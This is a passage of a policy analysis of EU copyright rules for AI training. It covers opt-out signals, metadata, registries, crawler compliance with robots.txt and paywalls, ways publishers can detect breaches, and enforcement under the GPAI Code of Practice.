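The protocol for individual files comes from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). It adds a reservation to the metadata of a file such as a photograph, so in principle the reservation stays with the file. The protocol uses a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) that records a file's origin and edits.

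The Disruptive Competition Project says web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files, and anyone can alter what remains. It adds that a camera's signature does not prove who owns the copyright, that ownership can change after the file is made, and that attaching identities to pictures could endanger journalists and dissidents.

In its reply, CEPIC urged the Commission to recognise another kind of file metadata, from the press standards body IPTC, alongside robots.txt, TDMRep and C2PA. News agencies and photographers have used IPTC metadata for more than 20 years to keep rights information with their pictures. This shows that metadata works within professional channels, but not that it survives on the open web, where crawlers collect much of their material. Open Future called C2PA valuable for media in managed channels but insufficient on its own.

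Metadata can be stripped from images, so photographers are right not to depend on it, but that is a poor reason for AI companies to ignore it where it survives. Uncertainty about ownership is a stronger objection, since a developer cannot tell whether the person who added a reservation had the right to do so. But the same objection applies to robots.txt, because website operators use it to refuse crawlers access to works they do not own.

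### A registry of reservations

A registry of opt-outs could cover copies that have lost their metadata. The Commission ordered a study of the idea, and Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that the study's findings were favourable. The study considered digital fingerprints, which are short codes that software calculates from a work's content. It cited the International Standard Content Code, whose fingerprints stay stable when someone renames a file, converts it to another format or makes a nearly identical copy.

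A photographer would register a picture's fingerprint together with a refusal. An AI company would calculate the fingerprints of the pictures it had collected and remove any matches before training. The refusal would then apply wherever the picture appeared, including on websites with no connection to the photographer. But the company would have to obtain a file before checking it, so the registry would mainly control use after collection.

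The study did not propose that the registry should decide who owns a work, so false registrations could remain a problem. The registry would supplement existing protocols rather than replace them. Open Future's comments on TDM.ai, which relies on the same kind of fingerprint, also suggest that running a registry at scale and getting developers to consult it would be harder than the fingerprinting itself. The United Kingdom considered a similar registry as part of a wider copyright reform that the government has since shelved.

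### The shared training signal

While the Commission's talks stalled, AI companies took up a signal of their own. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the IETF that would let a website refuse training by all participating companies at once:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first line names a use instead of a crawler. The lines follow existing robots.txt syntax, so crawlers' current software can parse them. The IETF's AI preferences working group had been developing a different method. IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) illustrates it with a new line, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. According to Sasson, Google's current software ignores lines it does not recognise.

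Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for Kelley's signal on the day he submitted it. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and promises to implement the signal "in the coming months". Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and that Google intends to start early that year. Kelley wrote that Anthropic had begun work on the signal, but did not say when Anthropic would finish. Press reports of a shared opt-out described the plan accurately, but none of the four companies had said it was already honouring the signal.

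It is not an IETF standard either. Anyone can submit such a draft, and people submit more than 1,000 a year (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The working group has not finished its own vocabulary, and the August version, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), states that its contents do not reflect consensus. Cooper reports that members had nearly agreed on definitions of training and search but were still arguing about other uses, such as grounding.

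The signal's effect will vary by company. Google plans to treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended, so if a newspaper uses it to refuse training, its content will also be excluded from grounding in the Gemini apps unless it expressly allows Google-Extended. Microsoft will offer a separate control for grounding. Existing robots.txt files will not trigger the signal, even if they disallow every crawler under `*`, because the `*` group cannot match the new name.

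Google described the proposal as consistent with the Code, which recognises robots.txt as a primary method for expressing preferences (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*). However, Measure 1.3 probably does not yet require signatories to obey the proposal. Under RFC 9309, a crawler follows the group with its own name or, if there is none, the `*` group, so it can comply with the standard while ignoring `__usage_ai-training`. Kelley's draft is not a later version of the protocol that the IETF has shown to be workable, and it has not qualified by either of the routes for other protocols.

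The signal has a better claim to be a valid reservation under Article 4(3). Software can find it and act on it, as the Hamburg court required, and a company that has announced support would struggle to deny this once its systems read the signal. The company could still object that the draft speaks of a "preference" against training, which is not obviously an express reservation of rights. A newspaper can reduce that risk by also reserving its rights in plain words in its terms. It should also keep its robots.txt lines for GPTBot and ClaudeBot, because the new signal governs only how pages are used after a crawler has fetched them.

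## Whether the commitment protects publishers

A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of AI products can put some behind a paywall and refuse crawlers in robots.txt for the rest. It can rely on Measures 1.2 and 1.3 to protect them only if the commitment covers the copying that harms the newspaper, the newspaper can refuse crawlers without losing too much, it can tell when a company breaks the promise, and a breach has consequences.

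### Copying outside the commitment

The measures probably do not cover retrieval, because both concern collecting data for mining and training. When ChatGPT opens a page to answer a user's question, OpenAI is not assembling a training set. A publisher could argue that extracting information from a page by machine is text and data mining whatever the purpose. But the measures mention mining together with training, and it is a stretch to describe a single page fetched for one answer as compiled data.

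Signatories already differ on whether their retrieval agents obey robots.txt. According to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026), OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches pages for ChatGPT, because a person started the visit. OpenAI removed earlier language about complying with robots.txt in December 2025. Google also states in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey it.

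The gap is smaller for paywalls because neither the law on circumvention nor the test that Advocate General Szpunar proposed in *Like Company* depends on why someone wants the article. A company whose chatbot bypassed a login wall to answer a question could face a claim under copyright law, even if the company had complied with the Code.

Retrieval matters to publishers because an AI answer can replace a visit to their site. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new web protocol, cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of the searches that produced one. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and some searches that produced summaries may have needed fewer clicks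 anyway.

Companies that have not signed the copyright chapter, such as Meta and Alibaba, have made no promise about paywalls, but their crawlers may still comply with publishers' restrictions. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which Meta's crawlers complied with robots.txt, as did those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a free archive of web pages.

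Measure 1.3 also does not cover articles that an AI company gets from an archive, such as Common Crawl's, if the company did not do the crawling or commission it. If a newspaper refuses GPTBot by name but forgets to refuse Common Crawl, Common Crawl can copy the open articles without ignoring any instruction. OpenAI could then download the archive without sending GPTBot to the newspaper's site.

Earlier drafts of the Code would have narrowed this gap. Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), a signatory acquiring a private dataset would have made reasonable efforts to get assurances from the supplier about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access to them and compliance with the mining exceptions. The signatory would also have checked whether these assurances were plausible. If they were insufficient, as they often would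 be for a dataset anyone can download, it would have studied the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents.

The third draft, by Peukert and Castets-Renard, reduced this to reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected a dataset had followed robots.txt, for example by reading the supplier's website. The check no longer covered lawful access, so a dataset full of articles taken from behind paywalls could have passed.

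The drafters removed the check from the final Code. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights and took part in the drafting consultations, reports in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* that the chair told participants the drafters might drop the check because every category of stakeholder had criticised it. Lawyers at William Fry, quoted in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, argue that the deletion allows unlawful content to enter training data undetected.

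The Code states that copyright law still applies to such datasets. This matters because a company that copies a dataset to train a model needs its own legal basis for doing so, even if the supplier was a research body that could rely on the research exception. But the newspaper must first discover that its articles are in the dataset. The second draft would have put some of that work on the company.

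### Whether publishers can afford to refuse

Szpunar believes that his interpretation of the press publishers' right "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position" (quoted in Schrepel). Chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news, so a publisher that can withhold its articles can also sell them.

Schrepel objects that Szpunar never considers what each side can do if negotiations fail. Because Google's bots serve both its search engine and its chatbot, a publisher that blocks them may disappear from the search engine that brings it most of its readers. Google can still base its answer on another newspaper's report. Schrepel also counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion and found that 18 had no source. None cited the five competition authorities that have examined this market since 2020. He accepts that missing sources do not make the claims wrong.

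This objection is fairly weak when a publisher refuses only AI training, since a newspaper can refuse Google-Extended and stay in Google Search. OpenAI likewise uses GPTBot for training and a separate crawler, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search results. The objection is much stronger when a publisher refuses to let its work be used in AI answers inside a search engine. A newspaper with an exclusive story has some leverage even then, but most news is available from several outlets.

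Refusing dedicated AI crawlers may still reduce a publisher's traffic. PPC Land reports research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The decline appeared in data on people's browsing, so it was not just a fall in bot visits. Lost referrals from chatbots are an unlikely explanation, because AI apps supplied only 0.05% of external referrals to European sites and 0.16% in North America in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday. The 7% figure is a reason for caution, but it does not show how blocking would drive readers away.

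A publisher's security provider can also link blocking AI training to blocking search. Cloudflare, whose network covers more than 20% of web domains, announced that from 15 September 2026 a customer's choice to block training would also block crawlers that combine training with search. It named Googlebot and BingBot as examples. Existing customers could opt out beforehand, but a newspaper that overlooked the change could have blocked Google's search crawler while trying only to stop training.

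Competition law may offer more help here than the Code, which only encourages signatories not to let a site's refusal harm its search indexing. The Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025. In June 2026 Google announced that publishers would be able to opt out of its AI search features without losing their ranking in ordinary results. The same day, the British competition authority ordered it to give publishers such a choice. The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a questionnaire with an August deadline in which the Commission asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision.

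*Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that five French organisations filed another complaint on 29 October, about the AI summaries and conversational search that Google had launched in France in July. They argue that these features can replace visits to their sites while giving publishers no effective control. Their public statement contains no traffic figures, and they have not published the complaint. The case could lead to binding changes or fines of up to 10% of Google's worldwide revenue, but the Commission had not decided it when the French groups complained.

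If Google's opt-out works as promised, a publisher can keep its articles out of AI answers without losing its search ranking, which would remove much of the risk Schrepel describes. Google could use a competing publisher's article instead, so the opt-out would not by itself give publishers the bargaining strength Szpunar assumes.

### How publishers can detect a breach

The most widely reported figures come from TollBit, a company that sells content licensing and bot monitoring. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. According to Digiday, the share reached 30% by the fourth quarter. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses on European sites. Because this figure covers page fetchers rather than all AI bots,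 it does not show an improvement on the 30%.

ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. But these figures do not show how often signatories break the Code, because TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address, including user-triggered visits that OpenAI says robots.txt may not govern. Page fetchers also collect pages for retrieval rather than training. The test in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers obeyed robots.txt is better evidence on training, although it predates the latest figures. Neither method detects a bot that passes as a human visitor.

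Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, got around this problem by building 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different details. One crawler might read that a fictional person came from New York, and another that the same person came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later answered "Los Angeles", the researchers could tell which crawler had supplied the information.

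After two months, the researchers took ten of the sites offline and used robots.txt to disallow all crawlers on the other ten. They questioned the chatbots one and two weeks later. Of the 18 chatbots that had revealed their sources, 12 still returned content from both groups of sites. These chatbots could have been using copies that they or a search engine had made earlier, so the result does not show that 12 companies ignored robots.txt.

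The same experiment showed how hard it is for publishers to know which crawlers to block. Ten of the 18 systems returned content that the researchers had given to the crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing or Brave, often even though the chatbot's provider had no connection with the search company. Six returned content given to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. The sample was small, and the researchers sent all their questions from one American university network.

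None of these measurements tested a paywall. A newspaper could adapt the method by showing each logged-in account a slightly different version of an article and then asking chatbots about it. A match would show which account the text leaked from, but not that a crawler had bypassed the paywall, because a subscriber might have copied the article to another site.

A publisher can also look at what companies disclose. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. According to the Commission, the summary should list large public datasets and the top 10% of domains scraped. It should also name the provider's crawlers and describe what they collected and when. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower.

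If a company scraped a million domains, its summary would list 100,000 of them. A large newspaper could expect to be listed if the company had crawled it heavily, but a local paper might be missing even if the company had copied its whole archive. Neither paper could learn from a domain name alone which articles the company copied or whether any were behind the paywall. The Commission recommends that providers give rightsholders more information about particular domains on request, but this is voluntary.

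The final Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but Measure 1.3 still requires them to publish information about their crawlers. The AI Office discussed this duty with signatories on 17 July 2026, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. COMMUNIA therefore overstates the change when it regrets that the final Code dropped all commitments to public disclosure. The Code also dropped a requirement more relevant to paywalls. Under the second draft, all but smaller companies would have had to document the steps they took to ensure lawful access.

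The Code's complaint process adds little protection for publishers. Under Measure 1.5, a complaint must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", which is difficult when the evidence is on the signatory's servers. The signatory need not act on a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or repeats one it has already answered. The measure also does not oblige the signatory to reveal which articles it holds. To find out, a publisher may need to use the right to information in EU law on enforcing intellectual property, which the Code does not affect.

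### What follows from a breach

Bypassing an effective paywall was unlawful before the Code, and training on an article copied that way already fell outside the text and data mining exception. The commitment adds a specific promise, and the company must answer to the AI Office for keeping it. The Office can demand documents that a newspaper might struggle to obtain.

The newspaper gains less, because a fine would not compensate it and the Code does not require a signatory to delete an article or retrain a model. The AI Office could order corrective measures, but damages for the copying would still have to come from a court or a settlement.

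Reports of the AI Office's work mention discussions with signatories and the formal requests for information of August 2026, but no finding that a signatory bypassed a paywall. It is too early to read much into that, since the office had held its full powers for only four months by December 2026. For now, the threat of enforcement rests on those powers, without any example of their use against this kind of breach.

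Publishers can get a faster result by blocking crawlers at the server. TollBit found that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose 336% in a year. Cloudflare announced that it would block training crawlers and page fetchers by default on pages with advertising, for new domains from September 2026. A server block works without the crawler's cooperation, unless the crawler can disguise itself. It may also strengthen the publisher's legal position, since defeating a block is more likely to count as circumvention than ignoring robots.txt.

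### Proposals for stronger and weaker rules

The European Parliament concluded in a resolution of 10 March 2026 that existing EU law, including the AI Act and the Copyright Directive, was not enough to deal with licensing and possible infringements by generative AI. It called for full enforcement, more transparency, help with voluntary licensing and fair payment for rightsholders. These demands go beyond the paywall commitment, which a company can keep without licensing any articles or paying for those it has already copied.

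In its reply, the Commission agreed with the aim of keeping copyright law relevant but promised mainly to investigate. It is reviewing the Copyright Directive, including the mining exceptions, and will examine whether the press publishers' right has helped publishers license their work. It will also assess whether current law can limit the harm when retrieval replaces visits to news sites, and consider ways to help rightsholders enforce their rights. The Commission describes the Code as a flexible instrument that it expects to update, so a check on third-party datasets could return without new legislation.

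In its response to the Commission's autumn 2026 consultation on copyright, Creative Commons, which provides free copyright licences, supports an EU registry of opt-outs, better identification of bots and letting publishers set conditions for access. It proposes a levy to support open information, but not a right to individual payment. It also wants a broad research exception that neither contracts nor technological protection measures could override. Under that exception, a publisher might have to let a researcher past a paywall that could keep out a company training a commercial model.

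Others think the rules are already too strict. Bruegel's *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025) criticised the third draft for making developers respect opt-outs, which it said covered 25% to 30% of online content. The think tank argued that developers can negotiate with a few large publishers but not with millions of rightsholders, so opt-outs shrink the training data without bringing most creators any money. It added that developers could avoid the measures, for example by training a model on another model's output.

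Bruegel accepted, however, that companies should not train on content they obtained by circumventing technical protection. Its main objection is to reservations on material that anyone can read. This position is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that training alone does not harm rightsholders' economic interests. A publisher that sells licences for training loses a sale when a developer takes the same articles for free. Szpunar assumed that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce the revenue from it.

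*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a brief funded by Meta and coordinated by the Lisbon Council, defends the present opt-out against proposals for mandatory licensing. It estimates that an unrestricted mining exception could add €1.2 trillion to EU output by 2035, and that letting rightsholders opt out would reduce that gain by €258 billion, to €942 billion. Biga compares the opt-out with a licensing regime that would substantially slow AI development, so the result depends heavily on the size of that slowdown. The estimate covers rights reservations in general and does not isolate the cost of respecting paywalls. A gain in total output also would not show that newspapers were better off, and Biga acknowledges that easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for its owners.
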